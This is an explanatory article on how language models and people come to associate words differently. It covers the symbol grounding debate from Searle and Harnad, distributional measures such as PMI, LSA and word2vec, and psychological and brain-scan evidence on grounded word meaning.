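# Word Meaning from Text and from Experience: Why Language Models and People Associate Words Differently

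## The symbol grounding problem

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn words from patterns in text. People mostly learn their first words among the things those words stand for, and a child who hears "dog" can usually see one. This difference may affect what people and models associate with a word. Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, compared people's associations to forty emotionally charged Slovene words with those of three language models. For *nevaren*, "dangerous", people offered "man", "dog" and "human being", which are possible sources of danger. The models offered "risky", "hazardous", "danger" and "protection", which are synonyms or closely related words. Vintar and Javoršek warn that forty words are too few to generalise from.

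The difference between people's and language models' word associations raises two questions. The first is why the associations differ, which experiments can address. Missing experience is the obvious explanation, but another, such as the way developers train chatbots to respond, might also account for the difference. The second question is what follows from the difference. Perhaps a system that has never met a dog cannot mean dogs by "dog", or cannot understand the word. Or perhaps it means the same thing as everyone else and only answers an odd question in an odd way. Philosophers were arguing about this long before chatbots, as part of the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them and not only to the people who read its output.

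### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle gave the problem its best-known illustration. He was arguing against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer running the right program literally understands things. He used as his example a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a man in a story orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying, a reader knows without being told that he did not eat it. Schank's program could give answers of that kind.

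In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English that tell him which shapes to pass out of the room when certain other shapes come in. The people outside call the incoming shapes stories and questions, the outgoing shapes answers, and the rules a program. Searle becomes so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he still does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that because he is doing everything the computer does, the computer cannot understand Chinese merely by running the program. Its symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that there are rules for handling their shapes, but the shapes are not about anything.

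Some of the AI researchers to whom Searle presented this case replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system (man, rules and scratch paper) does understand Chinese. Searle answered by supposing that the man memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. The system then contains nothing outside the man, and he still knows no Chinese. One can insist that the man now contains a second subsystem that does understand Chinese. Searle thinks this begs the question, since the only evidence for such a subsystem is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. That seems fair, but Searle's own argument has a similar problem. The man's report that he understands no Chinese settles the matter only if he would notice any understanding that went on inside him, which a defender of the subsystem denies.

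Another reply, which bears more closely on words and experience, is that a computer would understand if it were put inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle answers that he could sit inside the robot too. Some of the Chinese symbols he received would come from the camera, and some of those he handed back would move the legs, but he would not know this and would still be matching symbols he did not understand. Searle thinks programs fail to understand because they lack whatever it is in the biology of brains that produces mental states, not because they lack senses. He leaves open whether some other material could also produce mental states.

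### Harnad's dictionary and his way out of it

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad took up Searle's argument and drew a different conclusion from it. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks you to imagine learning Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters you look up leads only to more strings, which he calls a merry-go-round. The task is hard but perhaps not hopeless, because cryptologists do something like it with ancient languages. He thinks they can do it because they already have a first language and a good deal of knowledge of the world. He then asks you to imagine learning Chinese as your first language from the same dictionary. Harnad believes that nobody could get off the merry-go-round that way, and that a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position.

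In a footnote, Harnad adds that the whole of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. He gives no argument for this claim, which has new relevance now that developers train language models on enormous collections of text. A large body of text does contain something that a dictionary lacks, a record of how often words occur together, and Harnad notes in passing that cryptologists use word frequencies. How much a learner could get from that record is an empirical question.

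Harnad's own solution grounds symbols in the senses. He distinguishes discrimination, which is telling two horses apart and judging how alike they are, from identification, which is calling a horse a horse and not a mule. Discrimination needs only *iconic representations*, internal copies of the patterns that things cast on the sense organs, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. A person in effect lays one copy over another and registers the mismatch. These copies cannot support identification, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. Identification needs *categorical representations*, which are copies filtered down to the features that reliably separate horses from everything they might be confused with. Some of these filters may be innate, but most must be learned from experience. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn them if it received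 the copies together with feedback about their names.

The name "horse" then attaches to the filter, and "stripes" attaches to another. "Zebra" can be defined as "horse" plus "stripes", and a person who has never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight from that description. "Zebra" is therefore grounded through the two words that define it. A learner with only the dictionary would find three unknown words in the same entry.

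The scheme works very well for the word "zebra". Harnad holds that combining grounded names can produce the rest of a language, but he does not show this for words like "truth" or "agreement", and it is hard to see which sights and sounds one would combine for them.

Harnad also disagrees with Searle about the robot. Searle can run a chatbot's program himself because a program is the same whatever runs it. Harnad (2024) argues in *Language Writ Large* that sensing and moving are different, because a man who follows rules does not thereby acquire the robot's eyes and limbs, so he cannot take its place as he took the chatbot's. His finding that he understands nothing is then no evidence about the robot. Much of the disagreement arises because Searle considers only the part of the robot that manipulates symbols, while Harnad considers the whole machine, which also does work that is not symbol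 manipulation. They agree that chatbots do not understand. For Harnad, ChatGPT has no direct link from its words to things, only a verbal one that depends on the direct links of the people who wrote the text.

### What a language model is

Harnad's problem concerned programs that apply explicit rules to symbols. A language model has no such rulebook for words. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, describes it as a neural network (a large web of simple units joined by adjustable connections) that estimates how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. After "the cat sat on the", a trained model should give "mat" a high probability, and after "what is the capital of France?" it should favour "Paris". The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

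P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here each x is a token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and the bar means "given". In training, the network predicts the next token, which is hidden from it, and the training procedure then slightly adjusts the network's connections to make the true token more probable the next time. Nobody needs to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens. To write, the model draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Inside the network, each token is represented by a vector, a long list of numbers that varies with the surrounding words, so "play" gets one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play".

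The result of this stage is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or it may add four more questions. Chatbot developers train the model further, often on people's ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions and answers helpfully. This produces an *instruction-tuned* model. Schüle thinks that such training steers the output but leaves the model's representation of language largely as it was. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first posted in 2023, published in 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue instead that training for accurate answers can give a model's internal states the new function of tracking how the world is. This training may also affect word associations. If raters reward replies that sound like a good reference book, a model might respond to "dangerous" with "risky" because of those ratings, and not because it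 has no experience of things like dogs.

A *text-only* model learns only from text, while a *multimodal* model also learns from images and sometimes sound. Some recent systems are also trained on the positions and movements of a robot's body, and Coelho Mollo and Millière give Google's Gemini Robotics as an example. Harnad could not compare multimodal models with text-only ones in 1990. If a lack of senses makes a model's associations unlike people's, adding pictures should bring them closer to people's, at least for words about how things look.

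### Five meanings of "grounding"

By Harnad's definition, a neural network is not a symbol system, and he listed avoiding the grounding problem as one of the advantages of networks. But he had in mind networks that learn from the patterns objects produce on the senses, while a text-only model receives words. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore restate the problem for vectors, asking whether a list of numbers inside a model can be about dogs or rainstorms if the model has only processed text. They found that people who discuss this question use "grounding" in five ways.

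| Sense of "grounding" | What it connects | The case of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a word or internal state, and the thing it is about | "dog" and actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | a word, and perception or action within the same mind or system | "dog" and the look of a dog, its bark, the pull on the lead |
| Relational | a word and other words | "dog" and "pet", "furry", "animal" |
| Communicative | two speakers' uses of a word | you and a neighbour make sure that you both mean the same sort of animal by "dog" |
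| Epistemic | a word and a store of information | "dog" and a database entry with facts about dogs |

The learner with the Chinese dictionary has relational grounding in plenty and nothing else. A text-only model clearly has it too.

The referential and sensorimotor senses are easily confused because Harnad proposed the sensorimotor link as the way for words to reach things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish them. A link between "dog" and a stored picture joins two items inside the same system, and it doesn't explain what makes the picture a picture of dogs. People also talk about quarks and ancient cities that they know only from books, diagrams and instruments, and their words still seem to refer. Harnad answers that such words rest on others that do have a direct link, as "zebra" rests on "horse". Even so, a particular word can refer without a sensory link of its own.

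*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) divides grounding differently, into perceptual grounding, reliable channels of information from the world to a representation, and participation in a community whose members give one another reasons. Perceptual grounding is the same as the sensorimotor sense. The information channels belong with reference; Coelho Mollo and Millière treat them as one ingredient of it. Reason-giving is closest to the communicative sense, but it requires more than agreement between two speakers on a word.

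Experiments on associations bear mainly on the sensorimotor sense of grounding. If people answer "dog" with barking and wet fur and a model answers with "canine", that is some evidence about whether perception has shaped the links between words, but much weaker evidence about reference. Someone bitten by a dog as a child and someone who breeds spaniels will associate very different things with "dog", but they still use the word for the same animals.

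The dispute over whether a model's words are about anything concerns grounding in the referential sense. *A Categorical Analysis* argues that models get around the grounding problem without solving it, since they add nothing to whatever connects human language to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models do meet the conditions for reference, even without senses or a body. In their view, though, a system can have internal states that are about dogs and still have no mind and no understanding of language.

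## How word meaning is learned from co-occurrence in text

Harnad doubted that anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from any number of Chinese books. By then, linguists had spent decades studying how much they could learn about words just by recording where they occur. They proposed the *distributional hypothesis*, that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Simple counting methods depend on this hypothesis, and modern language models depend on it more loosely.

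### What Harris and Firth proposed

Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, defined a word's distribution as the sum of all its environments, meaning the other words that occur around it, each in its position. He compared "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". "Eye-doctor" can replace "oculist" in almost any sentence. The exceptions are mostly sentences that contain both, such as one explaining that an oculist is just an eye-doctor with a fancier name. "Lawyer" fits some of the same sentences, but people rarely talk of having the same lawyer examine their eyes for twenty years. Harris was interested in how often people produce such sentences, not whether they are true. He concluded that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution", so the difference between two words' environments gives a rough measure of the difference between their meanings.

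Harris's claim was modest. He said that a word's environments do not fully define its meaning, and he did not expect language to mirror experience, since people can have feelings that their language gives them no easy way to express. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who suggested the oculist example to him, still thought that nobody could establish a link between differences in meaning and differences in distribution.

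The British linguist J. R. Firth supplied the slogan that textbooks quote: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" In the synopsis of his theory that opens *Studies in Linguistic Analysis* (1957), the word in question is "ass", which keeps company with "you silly" and "don't be such an". Firth called this habitual company *collocation*. Cows, he pointed out, go with "milk" and "milking", while tigresses do not. (A tigress gives milk too, but nobody writes about milking one, so collocations record what people do and talk about as well as what things are like.)

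Firth treated collocation as only one part of meaning. Another was the "context of situation", which includes the speakers, what they are doing, the objects around them and the effect of their words. A collection of text preserves collocations but loses most of the situation. In *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette (2022) argue that Firth and Harris held distinct and often divergent theories, although textbooks credit both with the same idea. The difference matters for text-only models because, by Firth's account, they receive only part of what makes up a word's meaning.

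### Measuring how strongly two words go together

Counting how often two words occur together is not enough, because "the" occurs near almost everything. A better measure compares the count with what chance would produce. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, brought such a measure into language research from information theory. Its usual name is *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI:

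PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

P(a, b) is the probability that a short stretch of text, or window, contains both words, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities that it contains each word. A PMI of 0 means the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and each additional point doubles the ratio of P(a, b) to P(a)P(b).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection contains 1,000,000 windows. "Pain" occurs in 1,000 of them, "gain" in 500 and "sharp" in 2,000. If the words occurred independently, "pain" and "gain" would appear together in 1,000 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.5 windows on average.

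| Pair | Windows with both words | Expected by chance | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pain, gain | 50 | 0.5 | 100 | 6.6 |
| pain, sharp | 40 | 2 | 20 | 4.3 |

"Gain" has a much higher PMI with "pain" than "sharp" does because of the phrase "no pain, no gain". "Sharp" describes the feeling of a sharp pain much better, but PMI measures how words are used together, so a word from a common phrase can score higher than a word for how pain feels. "Sharp" also scores lower because it has other uses. Each time it describes a knife or a turn in the road, its total count rises, and so does the number of co-occurrences with "pain" expected by chance.

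Church and Hanks wanted a cheaper way to measure word associations than asking people. For one standard set of norms, a few thousand people had written down a word after each of 200 cues, and their most common responses to "doctor" were "nurse", "sick", "health", "medicine" and "hospital". Church and Hanks instead computed association scores from 15 million words of Associated Press news. "Doctors" scored highly with "dentists", "nurses", "treating" and "hospitals", and they judged the results not unlike the human norms. That is fair for "nurses", but the word with the highest score beside the singular "doctor" was "honorary", as in the university title, and "bills" and "visits" also scored highly. "Sick", the second most common human response, does not appear among the strong associations they printed.

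In Church and Hanks's list of things one can drink, drawn from 44 million words of news, "martinis" had a PMI of 12.6 with the verb "drink" from three occurrences, while "water" had only 7.2 from forty-three. Water appears with many other verbs in the news, which lowers its score with "drink". A score based on three occurrences is also unreliable, and for their word-pair scores Church and Hanks ignored pairs they had seen five times or fewer.

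The results also depend on the size of the window, which is how close two words must be to count as occurring together. Small windows favour fixed expressions such as "bread and butter", and larger ones favour words that belong to the same topic. Church and Hanks chose five words as a compromise. The list of words associated with "pain" therefore varies with the collection of texts, the window and the formula.

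### Appearing together and appearing in similar contexts

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is high for "pain" and "killer", which often appear together but have very different meanings. "Pain" and "ache" are similar in meaning, and either would fit "a dull ___ in my back", but they may seldom appear side by side because a speaker usually picks one or the other. *A Solution to Plato's Problem* (Landauer and Dumais, 1997) makes the same point with "overweight" and "corpulent", which are near-synonyms but rarely turn up in the same remark.

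The distinction helps describe the Slovene experiment more clearly. The models answered "dangerous" with words that can replace it in a sentence, such as "risky", while people answered with words it can describe, such as "dog". "Dangerous dog" is an ordinary phrase in English, and presumably in Slovene, so a model could learn the link from text. Something other than missing information would have to explain why the models favoured words of similar meaning.

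Measuring similarity of context takes one more step. List how strongly a word goes with every other word in the vocabulary, and the resulting row of numbers is a simple word vector. Two words have similar contexts if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. The *cosine* of the angle between the vectors measures this:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (length of u × length of v)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For vectors without negative numbers, the cosine runs from 0, when the words share no contexts, to 1, when their contexts occur in the same proportions. Dividing by the lengths stops a common word from looking different from a rare one merely because its counts are larger.

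Here are three invented vectors with only four context words each, using plain counts to keep the arithmetic short.

| | water | weather | tap | chilli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| cold | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| scalding | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

For "hot" and "cold", the numerator is 1,600 + 1,200 + 400 + 0 = 3,200 and the vector lengths are 54.8 and 60, so the cosine is 0.97. For "hot" and "scalding" it is 0.81, so by this measure "hot" is closer to its opposite than to a word for extreme heat.

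Opposites usually have this problem because they differ in one respect and agree in nearly all the others. "Hot" and "cold" both describe temperature and apply to drinks, rooms and days, so either word fits in most sentences that contain the other. The text does contain evidence of the difference, here in the chilli column, which a method designed to look for it could use. But a single score for overall similarity hides the difference, even though it matters to someone who has touched a hot stove.

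### From counting to predicting

Another weakness of long rows of raw associations is that two words of similar meaning have a low cosine if they happen not to share contexts in the collection. Landauer and Dumais tackled this with *latent semantic analysis*, or LSA. They took 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students and built a table with 60,768 rows, one per word, and 30,473 columns, one per text sample. Each cell contained the number of times the word occurred in the sample, adjusted so that words spread evenly over many samples counted for less. They then compressed the table with singular value decomposition, a standard mathematical technique, so that 300 numbers represented each word.

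They explain why compression helps with an example about three houses. Jack, looking down from a hill, estimates that house A is 5 units from B and 5 from C, and that B and C are 8 apart. He then mentions that all three are on one straight road. His estimates cannot all be right, since the two shorter distances should add up to the longest, and a better set is 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Because the houses lie along a line, each estimate can be used to correct the others. In the same way, fitting 60,768 words into 300 dimensions makes each count affect the vectors of other words. "Gears" and "brakes" may seldom occur in the same passage, but both occur with "cars", so compression can move their vectors closer together.

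Landauer and Dumais tested LSA on 80 synonym questions from the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, by choosing whichever of four options had the highest cosine with the given word. LSA scored 64.4%, while a large sample of applicants to US colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%. After a correction for guessing, LSA scored about 53%, against 16% for the same table without compression, so most of its success came from what it inferred across passages. Landauer and Dumais also simulated a schoolchild's reading and estimated that about three quarters of the vocabulary gained from a passage consisted of words that were not in it. That estimate is weaker evidence than the test scores because it depends on many assumptions about what children read. The test scores are also limited evidence, because a measure of shared contexts should be especially good at finding synonyms.

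*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov et al., 2013), a paper by researchers at Google, described *skip-gram*, a method that learns word vectors by prediction instead of counting. It later became part of the software package word2vec. Skip-gram goes through a text, uses each word's vector to predict the words around it, and adjusts the vectors when the predictions are poor. The resulting vectors capture relations between words as well as similarity. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". In a test with thousands of such questions, on subjects such as capitals and currencies, skip-gram answered 55% of the questions about meaning correctly, with even synonyms of the correct answer counted as mistakes.

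Predicting one word out of a million is slow. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) therefore introduced *negative sampling* in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. For each real pair of neighbouring words, the procedure creates *k* decoy pairs by choosing random words as neighbours, then adjusts the vectors to distinguish real pairs from decoys.

This looks like a different way of learning from counting, but Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that the two have the same target. Each word w has a vector, and each context word c has another. The estimated probability that a pair is real depends only on their dot product, w·c, which you get by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results:

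P(real) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c))

Let #(w, c) be the number of times the pair occurs among |D| real pairs, and #(w) and #(c) the number of real pairs that contain each word. The procedure will also generate the same pair as a decoy about k × #(w) × #(c) / |D| times. The best estimate of P(real) is the share of real cases among all cases, real / (real + decoy). If you set this equal to the formula above and rearrange, you get e^(w·c) = real / decoy, and therefore

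w·c = log [ #(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ] − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k

If the invented counts for "pain" were counts of word pairs, and the procedure made five decoys for every real pair, "pain" and "gain" would occur 50 times as a real pair and 2.5 times as a decoy. The ratio is 20, and its base-2 logarithm is 4.3, which equals the earlier PMI of 6.6 minus log₂ 5 (2.3). The training never builds a table of PMI values, but it aims for vectors whose products would fill one in. Levy and Goldberg therefore say that it implicitly *factorises* the table, meaning that it splits the table into two smaller ones that reproduce it when multiplied.

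The proof assumes vectors long enough for every product to take its ideal value. Real vectors have a few hundred numbers, so training can only approximate these values, and it allows larger errors on rare pairs than on frequent ones. When Levy and Goldberg trained such vectors on Wikipedia, they fell between 6% and 39% short of the best possible value of the training objective. The trained vectors still did better on analogy questions than vectors made by compressing the table directly. Methods with the same target can therefore produce different vectors, depending on how they approximate it.

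Skip-gram gives each word one vector, whatever the sentence. "Bank" appears near "money", "loan" and "robbery" but also near "river", "swim" and "boat", so its vector has to blend them. Mikolov and colleagues pointed out that such vectors also ignore word order, and that no easy combination of "air" and "Canada" produces the airline. Modern language models also begin with one vector per token, but they avoid the blending by comparing the tokens in a passage with one another and adjusting the vectors accordingly. They predict each token from all the preceding text they can take in, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Counting cannot do this because nearly every long passage is new, so the network has to generalise from others. Schüle notes that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ different sequences of ten words. Levy and Goldberg's proof does not extend to predicting tokens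 from long passages.

### What "mere co-occurrence" leaves out

Critics sometimes say that language models learn only from "mere co-occurrence". This is roughly right about where a text-only model's information comes from, provided that "co-occurrence" covers whole sequences as well as pairs of words. It also fairly describes what skip-gram is trained to capture. But it poorly describes how a modern model works, because the source of a system's information doesn't determine what the system does with it. Even LSA, which starts from only counts, can relate two words that never occur together.

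In one story, Maria leaves her keys in a bowl, and her brother puts them in his coat and wears the coat to work. The next sentence begins, "When Maria woke up, her keys were at". Word associations would favour "home" or "the door", but the right continuation is "her brother's office". The way to get this right reliably, in this story and in thousands of others with different objects and people, is to keep track of where things are. Training rewards whatever improves predictions, so it can favour an internal process that represents the situation the text describes. This argument shows only that such a process would improve predictions. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model has one, and the evidence is easy to misread.

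Some researchers have recovered the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from a model's internal vectors, as if the model contained a map and a timeline. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests how much of this information is already in static word vectors, with no sentence processing, and finds much of it there. The static vectors also distinguished sentences describing pain from closely matched controls, and identified which of twelve emotions a story was about when the story never named it. So the words people use around pain clearly mark the subject, although a system could detect this without ranking "sharp" above "gain" as a word related to pain.

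The language models did better on several of these tasks, sometimes by a lot. Where the study could examine this advantage, it came mostly from placing people in the right century and places in the right country, and much less from ordering them more finely, as a real timeline or map would. Part of the advantage came from working out which person or place a name referred to. When each Wikipedia entry had its own static vector, these vectors matched Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on years of death. Both models are small by 2026 standards, so the result is weak evidence about the largest ones.

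*World Properties* weakens one kind of evidence that models go beyond word statistics, but it also suggests that those statistics are much richer than the word "mere" implies. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains some of this richness. How often two words for times occur together depends mainly on how far apart the times are, so January should appear with February more often than with June. Similarly, how often two words for places occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places. Vectors that fit these frequencies put the months in a circle, historical years along a curve and places on a bent sheet resembling a map. The paper proves this for simple word-vector models and finds that the predictions also hold for a range of larger models.

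These systems learn that December comes next to January without being told, because people live through the months in order and write about them accordingly. Text is an uneven record of the world, since people seldom write down what everyone already knows, but its patterns are not arbitrary. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with older AI programs, in which a programmer could have swapped one symbol for another without changing anything. A word vector depends on how people use the word, so the vectors for "January" and "June" cannot be swapped in this way. It is an open question whether such relations between words could be enough to give them meaning, as conceptual-role theories in philosophy suggest.

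## How experience shapes word meaning in people

People learn many words from reading and conversation, much as a language model does, but they also experience things those words describe, such as dogs, cold and embarrassment. Psychologists disagree about whether these experiences become part of what words mean to people or merely accompany the meaning. If they are part of the meaning, a system that learns only from text lacks that part, however well it learns how words relate to each other.

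### Three theories

In the classic theories of the 1970s and 1980s, people think in *amodal* symbols, which belong to no particular sense. The mental symbol for a dog would be as arbitrary as the word "dog", and you would use the same symbol whether you saw the dog, heard it or read about it. In 1999 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed that the mind can do without such symbols. His theory of *perceptual symbol systems* became a leading version of *grounded cognition*.

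In the encyclopedia entry *Grounded Cognition*, Barsalou (2026) explains the theory with the example of a dog. When you play with a dog, your memory records the states of your brain's systems for perception, movement and emotion. Your brain can later partly replay those states, producing a *simulation* of the dog when it isn't there. Memories of many dogs combine, perhaps around the word "dog", into a concept that can stand for dogs in general. Deciding whether to take a dog on a crowded train would then involve something like picturing it there and feeling it pull on the lead. The theory predicts that these brain systems will be active when people think about what words mean. Barsalou also applies it to abstract words, so text alone should leave out part of the meaning of "truth" as well as "dog".

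Allan Paivio's theory of *dual coding*, from around 1971, gives experience a smaller role. Paivio thought that people store concrete words such as "rose" both as words and as mental images, but abstract words such as "purity" only as words. If he was right, a model that learns from text should match people well on abstract words and less well on concrete ones.

Max Louwerse's *symbol interdependency* hypothesis (2011) gives text a larger role. Louwerse agrees that perception connects words to the world. But because people use words to talk about what they perceive, the links between words come to reflect how things look, sound and feel. The map-like arrangement of place names in word vectors is a good example. A person can often rely on these links without simulating the perception. On this view, adding pictures to a text-based model should improve it only a little. One reason for doubt is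 that vocabulary is coarser than perception. *Visual and Affective Multimodal Models of Word Meaning in Language and Mind* (De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Japanese word *ashi*, which does not distinguish a foot from a leg.

### Measuring experience with ratings

Researchers testing these theories usually measure how much experience goes with each word by asking people. The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, published in 2020, contain average ratings for about 40,000 English words, with six ratings per word for perception and five for action. For example, people rated how much they experience thunder by hearing, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (greatly). They did the same for sight, touch, taste, smell and interoception, which is sensing one's own body from within, as with heartbeat or hunger. Other raters judged how much they experience each thing through actions of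 the foot or leg, the hand or arm, the mouth or throat, the rest of the head, and the torso.

The Glasgow Norms, published in 2019, contain ratings of about 5,500 English words on nine scales. One scale is valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant a word's meaning is. For example, people rate "funeral" from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive). Another is arousal, or how exciting or calming the meaning is. Others measure how concrete a word is, how easily it brings an image to mind, and how early in life people learn it.

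These ratings describe what people report about words, which is not quite the same as what happens in their minds when they use them. Someone who has never smelled a skunk will probably still give "skunk" a high rating for smell, because they have heard that skunks stink. Averaged ratings also hide differences between people, such as a spaniel breeder and someone bitten by a dog as a child. Researchers can also ask a language model how strongly thunder is connected with hearing, and it may answer well from text alone.

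### What associations contain that text leaves out

In free association, people give the first words that come to mind for a cue, without being asked about the senses. If their associations still draw on their experience, a model built from associations should match human judgments better than one built from text. *Predicting human similarity judgments with distributional models* (De Deyne, Perfors and Navarro, 2016) compared the two. The text-based model was word2vec, trained on 2.16 billion words from sources including film subtitles, fiction, newspapers and websites. The association-based model used three responses per person from more than 85,000 volunteers, covering about 10,000 cues.

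They first followed chains of associations, giving longer chains less weight, and then turned the results into word vectors using pointwise mutual information, which is also used on text. People had given 92 different responses to "tiger". Following the chains added more than 500 indirect associations, including "zebra", "cheetah" and "claws", which nobody had given for "tiger".

De Deyne and colleagues then compared both models with eight sets of human judgments about how similar or related words are. They used a correlation, which is 1 when the model ranks the word pairs exactly as people do and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. The association-based model averaged 0.82 and word2vec 0.69, although the association data had only about 270 responses per word. Vectors that other researchers had trained on 840 billion words of text reached only 0.70.

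De Deyne and colleagues suggest that text doesn't fully capture word associations, partly because people write to inform one another. "Yellow" is a very strong associate of "banana", but the words occur together relatively rarely because most bananas are yellow and people seldom have reason to mention it. They also cite brain scans in which areas linked to mental imagery were active while people produced associations.

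The result may instead arise because people search their memories in much the same way when giving associations and judging similarity. *Predicting Lexical Norms* acknowledges this problem in a related comparison, in which associations also beat text at predicting how pleasant or exciting people find words. A better test would add information from experience, such as pictures, to each model and compare how much each improves. If associations already contain visual information, pictures should help the association-based model less than the text-based one.

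De Deyne and colleagues ran this test in 2021. Forty people saw 100 sets of three concrete words from the same category, such as "falcon", "flamingo" and "penguin", and chose the two most related words in each set. Another forty did the same with abstract words, such as "bliss", "madness" and "paranoia". For visual information, the researchers used an image-recognition network to turn photographs of the concrete things into lists of 2,048 numbers. For emotional information, they used nine ratings per word for valence (pleasantness), arousal and dominance, mostly separate averages for men and women. They combined these numbers with the word vectors and chose the mixture that best fitted people's answers.

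| Words | Model | Correlation alone | Correlation with added information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Text | 0.64 | 0.75 (photographs) |
| Concrete | Associations | 0.76 | 0.81 (photographs) |
| Abstract | Text | 0.62 | 0.74 (emotion ratings) |
| Abstract | Associations | 0.82 | 0.82 (emotion ratings) |

The *human ceiling*, how well one half of the participants predicted the other half, was 0.92 for concrete words and 0.90 for abstract ones. Photographs and emotion ratings helped the text-based model much more than they helped the association-based one. De Deyne and colleagues conclude that people draw on images and feelings when they produce associations.

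The evidence for this is stronger for abstract words than for concrete ones. The text-based model started further below the ceiling, so it had more room to improve. For concrete words, photographs closed about two fifths of its gap to the ceiling and about a third of the association-based model's gap, which is not a large difference. For abstract words, emotion ratings closed over two fifths of the text-based model's gap and none of the association-based model's. However, emotion ratings, unlike photographs, are human judgments about words, so part of their benefit may come from adding any human judgments at all. Choosing the best mixture also slightly favours the combined models, since a mixture can give the extra information no weight.

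The text-based model did no better on abstract words (0.62) than on concrete ones (0.64), which counts against Paivio's theory that people store abstract words only verbally. The nine emotion ratings alone reached 0.51 for abstract words, a high score for so little information. This fits the theory of Gabriella Vigliocco and colleagues that people ground abstract words partly in their feelings.

The evidence for Louwerse's hypothesis is somewhat stronger. When De Deyne and colleagues switched to vectors made from 840 billion words, the benefit of adding photographs halved, while the benefit of adding emotion ratings did not shrink. The larger collection apparently contained more about how things look. Nobody reads 840 billion words in a lifetime, so this result is more about what a very large text contains than what people could learn from language. These text-based models also give each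 word a single vector, so the results may not carry over to modern language models.

How closely text-based models match people's similarity ratings also depends on which word pairs are tested. These models easily distinguish a dove from a butterfly, but the words "dove" and "pigeon" occur in similar sentences, and the birds differ mainly in appearance. When De Deyne and colleagues restricted an older set of similarity ratings to pairs within one category, the text-based model's correlation dropped from 0.73 to 0.46, and adding photographs raised it to 0.61. They argue that many standard tests have made text-based models look better than they are by including too few such pairs.

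### Evidence from brain scans

Another approach is to measure brain activity while people read words. Fernandino, Conant and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding the Information Structure Underlying the Neural Representation of Concepts*, used functional MRI, which tracks neural activity through changes in blood flow. Participants read nouns such as "elephant", "hurricane" and "fate" in the scanner and rated how often they came across each thing in daily life. This task makes people think about a word's meaning without pointing them to its look or sound.

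The features recorded in a brain scan aren't labeled, so the team studied the similarities between words. They measured how similar the brain activity was for every pair of words. They then calculated the same similarities from six models and checked which model best matched the brain. Two of the models used categories, two used text (word2vec and a similar method called GloVe), and two used people's ratings of experience.

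*The Stuff of Thought is the Stuff of Experience*, a summary by the research team at the Medical College of Wisconsin, uses the example of a plate to show why the models differ. A plate is perceptually more like a frisbee than a spatula. It belongs to the same category as a spatula, because both are kitchenware, but in text the word "plate" is closest to "table".

All six models' tables matched the brain's better than chance, and the two based on experience ratings matched it best. But the models overlap, since things that look alike often belong to the same category and appear in the same sentences. The team measured how well each model matched the brain after removing what it shared with the others. Only the larger of the two experiential models, which has 48 ratings per word, still matched. This was true in both experiments, which used 300 and 320 concepts.

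The result is evidence that the brain organises concepts by experience in a broad sense. The 48 ratings cover time, cause and pleasantness as well as the senses, and a model with only eight ratings, for the five senses and three parts of the body, did less well. The main analysis also mostly covered brain areas that combine information from several senses, not the visual or motor areas where Barsalou's simulations should partly take place. Fernandino and colleagues first concluded that the brain's record of concepts is primarily experiential, but in a revised version of January 2022 they wrote more cautiously that it is experiential "at least in part".

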